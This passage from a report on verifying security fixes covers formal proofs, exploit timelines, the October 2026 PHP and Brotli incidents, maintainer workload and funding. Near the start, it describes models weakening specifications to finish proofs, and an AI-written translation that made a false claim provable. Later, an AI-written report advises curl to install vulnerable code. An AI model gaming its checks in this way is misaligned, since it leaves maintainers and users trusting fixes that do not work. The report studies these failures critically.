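If a model can write the proof, the obvious next step is to let it write the specification. The evidence that Tolmach and Klaus collect, from several studies, suggests that models are still bad at this:

- Researchers asked Claude to describe how Etcd, a database that runs on several computers, keeps its copies in agreement. Claude mostly reproduced the textbook description of the general method. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code.
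- Across leading models, such descriptions were almost always valid in form, but scored only about 46% for agreement with the real code.
- An AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. The computer accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original.
- Specifications that models wrote for programs in Verus, a verification tool for Rust, sometimes accepted wrong results and rejected right ones. AI reviewers missed a quarter of these failures.

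A bad specification can make a false claim provable. In an example from one of these studies, a model had to translate the statement that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51, which is false because the right answer is 45. The model's translation added a requirement that x be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could prove the false claim. Similarly, someone could prove that the photo library is safe for every caption that is both longer and shorter than 256 bytes. The kernel would accept that proof, but it would be worthless because no such caption exists.

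AI-written tests can go wrong in the same way, but a proof can be more misleading, because a claim that something holds for every input sounds more final than a claim that some tests passed. Training that rewards finished proofs can also encourage models to weaken the specification. Accord revises its specifications when it has trouble completing a proof. This is often right, since the first version may have been wrong, but someone needs to review the changes.

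Maintainers can easily test a specification with the PoC. The run that crashed the old program should violate the specification. If it doesn't, the specification doesn't cover the flaw, and proving that the patched program meets it doesn't show that the fix works. This test would catch an empty specification like the one above, but not one that forbids only the exact attack in the PoC, so a person would still have to read the specification.

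Tolmach and Klaus suggest a similar check for a model of the program, which is a simplified copy written in the proof assistant's language so that people can prove things about it. If the copy can run, a fuzzer can give it and the original the same inputs and look for different results. They prefer that a conventional tool produce the copy by fixed rules, because correcting one rule fixes every translation that used it. A language model may make a different mistake each time it writes a copy.

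An imperfect specification can still help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had a model describe one of the company's tools in Lean and other formal languages. A few short prompts led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus consider this a good result but not evidence that the tool is now correct.

### Keeping a proof valid when the code changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. After a patch, the proof checker has to check the proof again against the new code, and some steps may no longer hold. Repairing them can be a large job, and *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* (Fedorin, 2026) includes a section on it in its advice to language designers. Proofs do have one advantage over tests, because an old proof usually fails when the code it describes changes, while old tests may still pass.

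Proofs about compiled programs break especially easily, because a newer compiler can rearrange the instructions even if nobody has changed the source code. Debian would need a separate proof for each version of the photo library it ships, on every kind of processor it supports. A proof about the source code would survive a new compiler, but users would then have to trust the compiler. CompCert could remove that need for programs in the subset of C that it accepts.

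AI may make the repairs much easier. Category, which develops blockchain software, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 proving by hand that any transaction its system accepts can pay its fees. The company now guesses that AI agents could do more than 95% of such a proof, but AI-written proofs may be hard to maintain. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* warns that a model's formal description of a program can be correct but very hard to prove anything about, much as its code can work but be impossible to maintain. Starting again with each release would avoid this problem if it took hours, but if it took weeks, a maintainer would have to release an urgent fix before proving it.

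Category's proof was about a model of its system, not the running code, and such a proof can go out of date without warning. If developers patch the program but forget to update the model, the kernel checks the same proof against the same model and accepts it again, whether or not the patch works.

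## How much time is there to check a fix before attackers use the flaw?

Maintainers may have months to check a fix before they release it, but once it is out, attackers may be using the flaw in less than two hours. In some recent cases, attackers were using the flaw before the fix existed. Most checking therefore has to happen in secret, before release, but each extra day gives others more time to find the flaw or leak it, and AI has made both more likely.

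### A patch shows attackers where to look

When the photo library's maintainers release their new length check, anyone can compare the two versions and see that long captions were the problem. Applications that still use the old version then become easier to attack. If the fix is incomplete, people who have updated are at risk too, because the change draws attention to code that is still vulnerable.

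Attackers may not need the patch to find the flaw. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language, described using his own AI agents to look for a flaw he had heard a rumour about. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes him as saying that they found it "just by knowing roughly what it was about", and that he could have been attacking people well before the public patch. According to a reader's comment under the post, he was using Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was still asking for access to restricted models through Project Glasswing. If so, attackers wouldn't need the restricted models either.

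This is one expert's account of one success, so it can't show how often such searches fail. But it fits the kernel developers' experience that several people using AI tend to find the same bug on the same day. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026), Madhavapeddy's remedy is to patch and release faster, which leaves less time for checking.

As a rough calculation, suppose five more days of checking would halve the chance of an incomplete fix, from the 7% that Li and Paxson estimated to 3.5%. If a leak would do as much harm as an incomplete fix, the extra days are worthwhile only while the chance of a leak or rediscovery stays below 0.7% a day. A leak is probably worse, because it exposes every user before a fix is available, so the threshold would be lower. Nobody has published a daily rate to compare with it.

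### What "time to exploit" measures

Any figure for how quickly attackers use a flaw depends on when counting starts and who noticed the first attack, though news reports often give only one figure. UT Austin's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026) describes a flaw in WordPress, the software behind many websites, that let a stranger take over a standard installation without a password. Attacks began about 90 minutes after the emergency patch. webhosting.today (2026) reports that a login flaw in cPanel, a control panel for web servers, had a "zero-day window" of 64 days, the time attackers could use it before a fix existed.

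The table adds two flaws from October 2026, one in PHP and one in Brotli, a compression library from Google. The dates come from *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) and *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026).

| Flaw | Clock starts | First known attack | Time to exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPress | Patch, 17 July | The same day | About 90 minutes |
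| PHP | Patch, 21 October | 17 October | Minus 4 days |
| cPanel | Patch, 28 April | Before the patch | Minus 64 days |
| Brotli | Fix appears in the public code, 27 February | Reported 26 October | About 8 months |
| Brotli | Public warning, 21 October | Reported 26 October | 5 days at most |

The two Brotli rows describe the same flaw and the same attacks. The fix was public for eight months, and the attacks that researchers reported came only after the warning. An attacker could have quietly used the flaw before then, but the case suggests that people often overlook a published fix until someone says it matters. That is less reassuring now that AI agents can read every change to a project as it appears.

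The only recent average in these sources is second-hand. The comment under Schneier's post that lists Madhavapeddy's AI models also gives a mean time to exploit of minus seven days, credited to M-Trends, a yearly report from the security company Mandiant. The comment doesn't include a definition of the measure, but a mean can be negative only if attacks before the starting date count as negative times. A few flaws attacked in secret long before that date can then pull the mean below zero, even if most were attacked after it. For example, if attackers first used nine flaws two days after the patch and a tenth 88 days before it, the mean would be minus seven days, although nine of the ten patches came out before the attacks.

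Such averages also leave out flaws that nobody attacks, which seem to be the great majority. Garrity knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs that he credited to Anthropic's help. A maintainer with a newly reported flaw therefore can't treat the average as a deadline. It is more useful to ask whether anyone is already attacking the flaw and how many people know about it.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

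The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. Its emergency began with a fix that developers were too cautious to release. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a developer repairing something else in 2024 noticed signs of a flaw in how PHP handles running out of memory. Nobody knew how to attack it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions that other people maintain. The team worked by consensus and feared choosing wrongly, so work stopped and restarted for months, a delay the Foundation calls "a structural failure".

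On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported that a stranger could use the flaw to run code on a server. Calif was auditing PHP through Patch the Planet, a programme that Trail of Bits runs with OpenAI. OpenAI reported the same root cause that day, and the security firm Wiz reported further attack routes on 24 August. Three organisations had therefore found the problem within two weeks. As far as anyone knew, it had gone unexploited for more than a decade before that. The Foundation's security staff made the fix their top priority.

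The team gave the finished patch privately to large web hosts and to distributors, and planned to publish it on Thursday 22 October. The secret lasted until that week:

- On 17 October, one of Amazon's decoy servers, which exist to attract and record attacks, received an attempt to use the flaw.
- On 20 October, the CVE numbers of this flaw and a related one began to circulate online. Daubois (2026), in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team*, describes an anonymous post that somebody soon removed, a leaked screenshot of an attack tool and public confirmation from the security company watchTowr. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake.
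- The same day, PHP announced a release for 21 October. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the notice, which reserved the right to publish even sooner.
- Early on 21 October, the software supplier Chainguard published packages containing the fix, hours before the official release. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports the Foundation's complaint that any attacker could now study the fix while other users were still waiting. Chainguard did not respond to his request for comment.
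- Later that day, PHP released four corrected versions. One of the developers, Daniel Scherzer, pushed the changes at 6:30 in the morning after four hours' sleep, according to PHP Architect's *The PHP Podcast 2026.10.22* (2026).

The attempt on 17 October came three days before the rumours, so the public leak can't explain it. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, suggests that a skilled attacker either stole the details or found the flaw independently. The rumours did less damage than Madhavapeddy's experience suggests. The Foundation examined several supposed attack programs that circulated on the evening of 20 October and found that none worked.

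Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). By the next day Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had succeeded. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, said the flaw was more complicated to exploit than expected (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

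Irei asks whether the response was an overreaction. The lack of mass attacks doesn't answer that, because the large hosts had the patch early and many exposed sites were offline. Whittaker thinks the secrecy mostly worked, and that everyone was also lucky because the flaws were hard to exploit. Both of Whittaker's points seem right, and the same leak might have led to mass attacks if the flaw had been easier to exploit.

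### Did the PHP fix need correcting?

PHP's November release repaired seven critical flaws. Arghire (2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*) reports that the release dealt with an incomplete fix for the October emergency. Administrators who had updated in October had to update again four weeks later.

Haste doesn't explain the faulty fix very well, because the developers had worked on it for ten weeks and the leak brought its release forward by only one day. The code was probably a bigger problem, since nearly every request to a PHP server passes through it. Secrecy may have contributed too, because it limited how many people could examine the fix. The correction came far sooner than the six months typical of Li and Paxson's sample, with far more people looking at this fix.

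PHP deliberately took longer to fix another flaw, in the feature that tracks file upload progress. Details of it appeared two days after the emergency became news. Constantin (2026), in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix*, quotes the Foundation as saying that the flaw needed "a very unlikely combination" of settings. Slashdot's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the developers left the fix for the routine November release and advised users to turn the feature off. This was a sensible way to get four more weeks to check the fix, since an attack was unlikely and the workaround was simple.

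### Brotli's fix had no release

On the same day as PHP's emergency release, the developers of Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers, also announced a critical flaw. It was in Brotli, which Node.js includes. Hostile compressed data could make Brotli write outside its reserved memory, much as the long caption does in the photo library, which could let an attacker run code.

Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake on 27 February, but they published neither a new version nor a warning, so Node.js and the many other programs that include Brotli kept the faulty code. They released corrected versions only in the week of the Node.js announcement. Soon afterwards, the security company ELLIO recorded attacks from an internet address previously used to attack PHP.

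By 27 October, nobody had reported a gap in the Brotli fix. This is modest evidence that the fix works, because the code had been public since February, though few people may have examined it before the announcement. Verifying a fix means answering four questions, and the Brotli fix may well have passed the first three in February. For eight months it failed the fourth, whether the fix reaches the versions people run.

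### Backport gaps

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, uses the term "backport gap" for a similar problem, in which maintainers repair a flaw in the newest code but never carry the repair into the version that people download. In an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, he said that his automatic search of open-source projects had produced thousands of results, some in well-known projects. It is unclear how many of these he had confirmed by hand.

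The maintainers usually know that they are fixing a vulnerability. The description of the change often includes the security advisory number, which helped Nisimi find the most serious cases and would help an attacker just as much. The fix doesn't reach older versions because backporting is mostly manual, and only the maintainers know which versions they still support. Some projects have set up a label that should start the backport automatically, but nobody applies it, or the automation doesn't work.

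A project needs a separate test that runs the proof of concept against every version it supports, because checking the new code more carefully would not close these gaps. cPanel avoided the gap for its login flaw in April 2026 by applying the change to its newest version and five older ones at the same time, according to the timeline in cPanel (2026). The company released updated versions about 29 and a half hours after confirming the flaw (it rounds this to 28) and under four hours after merging the change.

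### Canonical's two-week cycle

Distributors face the same choice between speed and checking every time they release an update. Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, once updated the kernel every three weeks. It then moved to a four-week cycle with an extra security update every two weeks, explaining that urgent fixes and regressions kept interrupting the old cycle. In September 2026 it announced a single two-week cycle for everything, citing the surge in CVEs in a post quoted by Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). AI discovery accounts for only part of that surge. The kernel developers now issue their own CVE numbers and treat almost any bug that affects a running system as a possible vulnerability, so Canonical has more CVEs to fix even where the danger hasn't grown.

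Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)* describes the work that has to fit into the schedule. Reviewers confirm that a patch fixes the intended problem without introducing a regression, weigh the risk of including it, and reconcile it with Ubuntu's own changes. At least two senior members of the kernel team must approve it.

A shorter release cycle doesn't have to mean less checking per patch. If a fix fails its tests, it waits two weeks for the next release instead of four, so the team has less reason to release it anyway. Each release also contains fewer changes, which makes a regression easier to trace. But a shorter cycle doesn't reduce the growing number of patches that reviewers have to read.

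### Many users install the fix late or never

On the day PHP released its patches, administrators had to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the new package and how to tell that it had arrived, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Greig cites a count by VirusTotal, a Google service that analyses malicious files, of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) ran versions that the PHP project no longer fixes, and only 85,000 (under 2%) ran the latest releases available before the emergency.

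Some older versions may contain backported fixes, but the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

One more day of checking makes no difference to those systems. It matters to administrators who install updates within hours, but they are also the first to suffer if the update is faulty. That weakens the case for rushing unless attackers already know about the flaw, as they did with cPanel. By one count, the number of servers that attackers had probably broken into was 44,000 on 30 April, two days after the patch, and fell to about 2,000 by 4 May as hosting companies finished updating. Another week of testing would have done a lot of harm in that case.

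### What a faulty update can cost

The faulty update that the security company CrowdStrike released in July 2024 was not a security fix, but the company had also built its update process for speed. It sent new attack-detection data to its customers' Windows computers all at once. The data made CrowdStrike's software read past the end of a list, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. A bug in CrowdStrike's automatic checker had let the data through. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could no longer start, so staff had to repair them by hand.

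Few faulty patches do that much damage. More often they break a feature or leave part of the flaw open. But an administrator who has had a bad update may well wait longer to install the next one, and the failure rates don't include this harm from rushing out patches.

### Ways to buy time

Temporary mitigations protect users while developers check the permanent fix. Canonical aims to make Ubuntu systems safer within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's publication, well before the patch is ready. It took a similar approach in May 2026 to Copy Fail, the kernel flaw that 1Password used in its study. Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026) explains that the security team first sent out an update that disabled the faulty part of the kernel, while the kernel team started its next cycle early to test the repair. Users who needed that part had to do without it. But the update didn't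 depend on a correct repair, which helped because the maintainers' first repair had an off-by-one error.

Mitigations need checking as well. Before PHP's release, people passed around changes to settings that might block the attack. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) lists several, along with a reply from a PHP developer, Gina Peter Banyard, that the only mitigation was to upgrade. Daubois writes that the stopgap that did help was missing from these rumours. cPanel's hurried script for detecting break-ins raised false alarms until the company corrected it. One of Madhavapeddy's proposals is "virtual patching", in which a network company such as Cloudflare filters out attacks before they reach the faulty program. This can protect sites whose owners never update, but only against attacks that the filter recognises.

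A staged rollout sends an update to a small group first, then to everyone else if that group has no trouble. It would have limited CrowdStrike's failure to a small share of the 8.5 million machines. It works less well for a security fix, because attackers can use the first group's copy to find the flaw. Attacks on WordPress started after 90 minutes, and at that speed a week-long rollout would leave the last group exposed for days. PHP avoided this problem by secretly giving the patch to large hosts, so that much of the rollout happened before publication. However, this meant more people knew about the fix, and one of them released it early.

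Being able to undo an update easily helps when it breaks something, but undoing a security fix also brings back the flaw. If the maintainers of the photo library ship a patch that garbles Japanese captions, users can safely go back to the old version only if they stop opening photos from strangers. It would be safer to ship the patch with a switch that turns captions off until the maintainers correct the fix.

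## Who checks the fixes now, and who is answerable for them?

In open source, the maintainers who wrote or accepted a fix are usually the ones who check whether it works. Most other organisations that handle the flaw or the update check something else, such as whether the flaw is real or whether the update installs without trouble. Maintainers are rarely legally answerable for a bad fix. In the EU, that responsibility is moving to companies that sell products containing the maintainers' code, though most of the new duties begin only in December 2027.

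### What each party checks

| Who | What they usually check | What they usually leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | Whether a report is right and whether the fix works | Whether products that copied the code have the fix |
| Company security teams | Flaws and fixes in the company's own products | Whether fixes to open-source parts are complete |
| Triage firms that Anthropic hires | Whether a flaw is real and how severe it is | The fix |
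| Linux distributions | Whether a fix works in older versions and breaks anything | Whether upstream missed another route to the flaw |
| CVE issuers | Whether a report describes a separate vulnerability | Whether a fix exists or works |
| AI companies | Whether a flaw is real and whether a patch has come out | Whether the patch works |
| Organisations that install updates | Whether an update is authentic, installs and breaks nothing | Whether it removes the flaw |

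Distributions come closest to checking fixes independently, since they review them for their own versions. But they start from the upstream fix, so they can easily miss an attack route that the upstream developers overlooked.

As published, the task of Anthropic's six triage firms ends with the report to the maintainers. Anthropic warns on its dashboard that a firm may confirm or reject a finding by mistake, and calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact than the number of confirmed flaws. That is fair, though a released patch may not work.

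SecurityWeek reports that a person has to approve every fix suggested by Claude Security, Anthropic's scanner for companies, before it goes into use. In open source, CNCF holds developers accountable for the AI-written code they submit. Both rules make somebody responsible for the patch, but neither can show how carefully that person read it.

### Fixes that nobody else looks at

A project with one active maintainer has nobody else to look at a fix before release. If the photo library were such a project, the person who wrote the length check would also approve it, rate the flaw and publish the warning.

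Larger projects do better, but few outsiders see their fixes in advance. At curl, the data-transfer program led by Daniel Stenberg, only the reporter and a security team of seven experienced maintainers can see a report while they work on it and draft a patch (Stenberg 2025, *From suspicion to published curl CVE*). The reporter is therefore often the only outsider who can test the patch before release. curl also issues its own CVE numbers. According to his weekly email of 13 September 2026, Stenberg cleared the inbox, assigned thirteen numbers and wrote all thirteen advisories in one week.

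Since 26 October, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, says that more than 90% of recent submissions fell below high severity, so anyone can now question the assessment or review the fix for most reports. Attackers can read both too, which is a sensible trade-off for minor flaws.

Secrecy also removes automatic checks. When a Linux kernel fix is posted to the public mailing lists, several parts of the project test it and hold it back until it passes, and the AI reviewer Sashiko reads it. A fix sent privately skips all of this and then goes to the lists anyway, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). The kernel's rules therefore tell people who find bugs with AI to post the fix publicly from the start, without explaining how to exploit the bug, and to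 send the proof of concept privately to the maintainers. This gives attackers an early look at the fix, which the kernel developers accept because they assume other people have already found the bug.

A fix can also pass every check and still leave unprotected some of the machines that need it. In October 2026, people discovered that anyone could work out eight private keys belonging to eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites. An attacker with such a key could impersonate a site. The Node.js developers released versions without eMudhra's two root certificates, which had made Node.js trust the company. But an administrator can also tell Node.js to use the operating system's list of trusted companies, which might still include eMudhra. In *Newsletter #017*, Gascón (2026) describes writing a further patch that rejects the eight keys whichever list Node.js uses. He works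 on Node.js and knew about the other lists, but no outside body had the job of looking for such a gap.

### How the workload has grown

| Project | Before | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel security list | 2–3 reports a week around 2024, about 10 a week in 2025 | 5–10 a day from January |
| curl | 3–4 reports a week in September 2025 | More than one a day in spring, about 10 a day for several days in October |
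| OpenJS Foundation | 3 CVEs published in all of 2025 | 146 published by 25 October |
| PostgreSQL | 248 changes to the version already in use, April–September 2025 | 433 in the same months |

The kernel figures come from Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026). Tarreau says the extra reports in 2025 were all "AI slop", whereas most of the 2026 reports are correct. Correct reports are more work because maintainers can't just dismiss them. Each one needs a fix, and somebody has to check the fix. The kernel team had to bring in more maintainers.

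Duplicate reports add to maintainers' work. In May 2026 Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained that maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to weeks-old fixes, according to Tom's Hardware. In November he thought the worst might be over, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026), although the latest test version of Linux was again large, partly because he had been too busy to fit everything into the previous one.

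The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, issues CVE numbers for some of them. The count rose from 3 to 146, but that probably overstates the growth, because some projects may have started getting their CVE numbers from the Foundation during that period. Gascón says Node.js and Electron still get theirs elsewhere.

Haas (2026), in *Postgres 19 is late, and it's AI's fault*, explains that developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, were repairing old versions when they would otherwise have been reviewing the new one. Between 27 August and 15 September, unusually late, they removed three large features from the new version. The release, normally between mid-September and mid-October, slipped to November at the earliest. Haas, who can approve changes to PostgreSQL, writes that AI can draft fixes, but people, who "have not gotten any smarter", still have to review them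 because the drafts are not always correct.

This is some of the best evidence that review limits the supply of fixes. The limit isn't absolute, because PostgreSQL's developers repaired far more bugs than the year before by reviewing other things later. CNCF describes a similar shift in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. Many flaws there were still waiting for triage when developing and releasing fixes began to cause delays too.

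### What happened when maintainers took a break

curl accepted no vulnerability reports between 1 July and 3 August 2026. In *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026), he told users that if an emergency arose, the maintainers would read about it in August, unless the user had a paid support contract. The project also postponed its next release by two weeks to leave time for a backlog.

Very little of that backlog appeared. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of 5 June that more than one report a day had been arriving in spring, so a month's closure might have left more than 30 waiting. In his 8 August email, he counted seven in the first week after the break, one of which described a real, low-severity flaw. Either the finders had lost interest or they were in no hurry. By mid-September the reports were coming in waves again, so the break gave the maintainers a rest but did not reduce their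 work for long.

The break also risked violating an official rule that requires curl, as an issuer of CVE numbers, to respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, recalls replying that the maintainers could ignore the rule, and that the body supervising curl as an issuer could assign numbers in an emergency. No emergency arose. Stenberg did not know whether attackers had benefited from the break, though he thought it unlikely.

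The OpenJS Foundation followed curl's example and stopped its security work from 17 September to 6 October. Volunteers watched for emergencies, but none occurred, and the Foundation issued no CVE numbers during the pause. It had already published 34 CVEs in September, its highest monthly total. Gascón writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security triage and patching for JavaScript software, and that another joint break is likely around the end of the year.

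Neither pause led to a known disaster, but each lasted only a few weeks, so this is weak evidence that pauses are safe. curl's pause was the riskier of the two, because anyone without a paid support contract had to wait until August to report even an urgent flaw.

### OSS Scanner and curl's 45 reports

While projects were closing their inboxes, Anthropic was short of people to check its findings. On 8 October 2026 it launched OSS Scanner, which sends AI-written reports without human review to projects that ask for them, sometimes with a suggested patch. Maintainers can specify what to test, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they want, and they can pause the reports. Pogorelec notes that unreviewed findings have no compulsory 90-day deadline, although the 90 days may start if Anthropic later confirms a finding.

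Published judgements of the service seem to contradict each other.

| Who judged | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration testers, for Anthropic | 97 high- and critical-severity findings in 48 projects | 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicates, 1 was invalid |
| VulnCheck, 9 November | curl's decisions on the 34 reports public by then | 19 rejected as vulnerabilities, 6 confirmed as low severity, 9 undecided |
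| curl's maintainers, 18 November | All 45 reports | 5 vulnerabilities, 36 ordinary bugs, 3 not bugs, 1 completely wrong |

Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, meanwhile, had praised Anthropic's reports.

All of this can be true because the judges looked at different findings and asked different questions. Anthropic's testers looked only at findings that seemed serious. In curl, Claude rated 44 of the 45 flaws low severity and one medium. curl's maintainers had also run other AI tools on their code, so the worst flaws were probably already gone.

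The larger difference is in what counts as success. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, calls the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, compared with 96 of the 97 (99%) in Anthropic's test. If only vulnerabilities count, curl's share falls to 11%. curl had also raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, so the maintainers might have accepted more of the same reports as vulnerabilities a year earlier. Arapov was praising how easily an engineer can confirm a report that comes with a working attack, but such a report can still describe a trivial bug.

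None of curl's 45 reports went through the outside firms whose reviews Anthropic's true positive rate measures. Curl's rejections therefore don't bear directly on that rate, though VulnCheck argues that they cast doubt on it.

The one wrong report matters most for checking fixes. It told curl's maintainers to replace correct code with a worse version, which would have created the vulnerability the report warned about. For the photo library, the equivalent would be a report recommending that the maintainers remove the new length check. curl's maintainers knew the code well enough to notice the mistake, but a tired volunteer, or a model following the report's advice, might miss it.

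Some of the suggested patches were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Thirteen days after the email arrived, the maintainers had not dealt with 11 of the reported bugs and had not started on 23 others that Claude had listed as ordinary bugs. Stenberg notes that AI tends to find problems no user has run into, and says curl may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this trivial.

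According to his email of 14 November, he had joined because Anthropic had recently found a high-severity flaw in curl. He also reasoned that other people with AI tools would otherwise have found the same bugs and reported them separately. That is a good argument for the service, since one batch without duplicates takes less sorting than 45 reports from strangers. But maintainers, whom Anthropic doesn't pay, still take over the work of confirming the findings from firms that it does pay.

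According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* page, the service is for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, so it is least suited to the projects that most need help. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft instead checked the findings themselves before sending any to maintainers. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, report that this checking reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 private reports for six projects. Each project still received about 16 reports on average, but the finders had already done the sorting.

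### Who pays for checking?

CNCF lists three things that companies can give open-source projects: money for AI models and tools, professional triage, and the time of their own expert employees. Only the employees' time is likely to add people who can judge a fix.

Anthropic's $35 million fund belongs mostly to the first kind, because it consists of Claude credits. According to SecurityWeek, it follows $4 million in earlier support. In 1Password's trial, a patch attempt with Claude Opus 4.8 cost $2.81. At that price, the whole fund would pay for more than 12 million attempts, far more than anyone could review. Credits can also pay for AI reviewers, which save some human time, but a person would still have to judge the patches they pass.

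Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits, pays for more human work by having the firm's engineers work alongside the AI. It also funds searches for flaws, including the audit in which Calif found the PHP flaw, which PHP's own team then had to fix. A maintainer must also review every change that Trail of Bits proposes.

Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation project that began with funding from Microsoft and Google, comes closer to paying for reviewers. Its grants can cover salaries, and have paid for a security developer at the Python Software Foundation. Someone in that role can help many projects with their reports and procedures, but can't know each project's code as well as its maintainers do.

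Users give little money directly. Two companies became "gold" sponsors of curl in 2026 for $1,000 a month each, according to Stenberg's email of 12 June. At $100 an hour, each sponsorship would pay for ten hours of an engineer's time a month, enough to judge five reports if each takes two hours. In October curl was getting about ten reports a day. Companies can also buy support contracts, and curl's July break gave them a good reason to, since only customers with contracts could get help with a flaw, but none signed up. Stenberg concluded that commercial users were not worried.

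### Who is legally responsible for a fix?

Most open-source licences provide the software without any warranty, so a company that ships the photo library in its product generally can't sue the maintainers over a bad patch. Anthropic finds many of the flaws but leaves most decisions to maintainers. According to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, it generally accepts their view of a flaw's severity unless it has good evidence that attackers are using the flaw. If they don't reply within 15 days, Anthropic aims to pass the flaw to an outside coordinator and publish it when the deadline arrives, but neither step produces a fix.

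The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts the responsibility on the manufacturer, meaning whoever sells a product with software in it. Its duties come in two stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that attackers are using. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or other remedy available.
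- From 11 December 2027, they must also repair flaws without delay, test their products regularly and provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. Serious breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of these duties requires an outsider to check a particular fix. But a manufacturer that releases an incomplete fix must still repair the flaw, and presumably must report again if attackers exploit what remains of it. This gives companies a new reason to pay for checking, although a rule demanding repairs "without delay" also encourages them to work quickly.

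The Act does not cover volunteers who publish open-source code without selling it. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use count as "stewards" and have lighter duties. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) lists these as keeping a cybersecurity policy, reporting flaws that attackers are exploiting and cooperating with the authorities, with no fines for failing to meet them.

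If dozens of applications use the photo library, each seller will be responsible for the library's flaw in its own product, and the library's maintainers won't be. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will also have to tell the component's maintainers and share any fix it has written. Maintainers could receive tested patches from paid engineers this way, but a volunteer could also have to review dozens of reports about the same missing check, each with a different patch.

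The United States has cut back one of its public checks. NIST's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) used to add severity scores, lists of affected products and links to most published CVEs. Since April 2026, NIST has given priority to flaws that attackers are known to use and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that NIST classes as critical. It still lists the others but may never add these details. It also no longer routinely scores a flaw when the issuer of the CVE has supplied a score. The cutback is understandable given the number of CVEs. Gascón cites a count of 86,430 published in 2026 by 25 October, more than twice the number by the same date in 2025.

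The cut at NVD means users lose a second opinion on how urgent a flaw is. When a project such as curl issues its own CVE numbers, the severity score may now come only from the people who wrote the faulty code. They usually know the code best, but outsiders can disagree sharply about a flaw, as they did over PyYAML's remaining hole. The cut doesn't reduce testing of fixes, because NVD's analysts never tested whether fixes worked.

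The cut will also make failed fixes harder to count. The studies by Li and Paxson and by Qi and colleagues both relied on NVD's links between flaws and patches. Flaws outside NIST's priorities may now lack these links unless the issuer adds them, and many of those flaws will be in the small projects where a fix is least likely to be double-checked.

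## Do bug bounties and exploit buyers pay for working fixes?

Bug bounties and exploit buyers hardly ever pay for working fixes. A bug bounty is a reward that a software maker pays to people who report flaws, whether or not the fix works. Exploit brokers buy working attacks and resell them, often to governments, so a good fix makes those attacks useless. A few smaller schemes do pay for repairs when maintainers accept a patch or when it passes automatic tests, but their published terms don't require anyone independent to try to break the patch first.

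### What the two kinds of buyer offer

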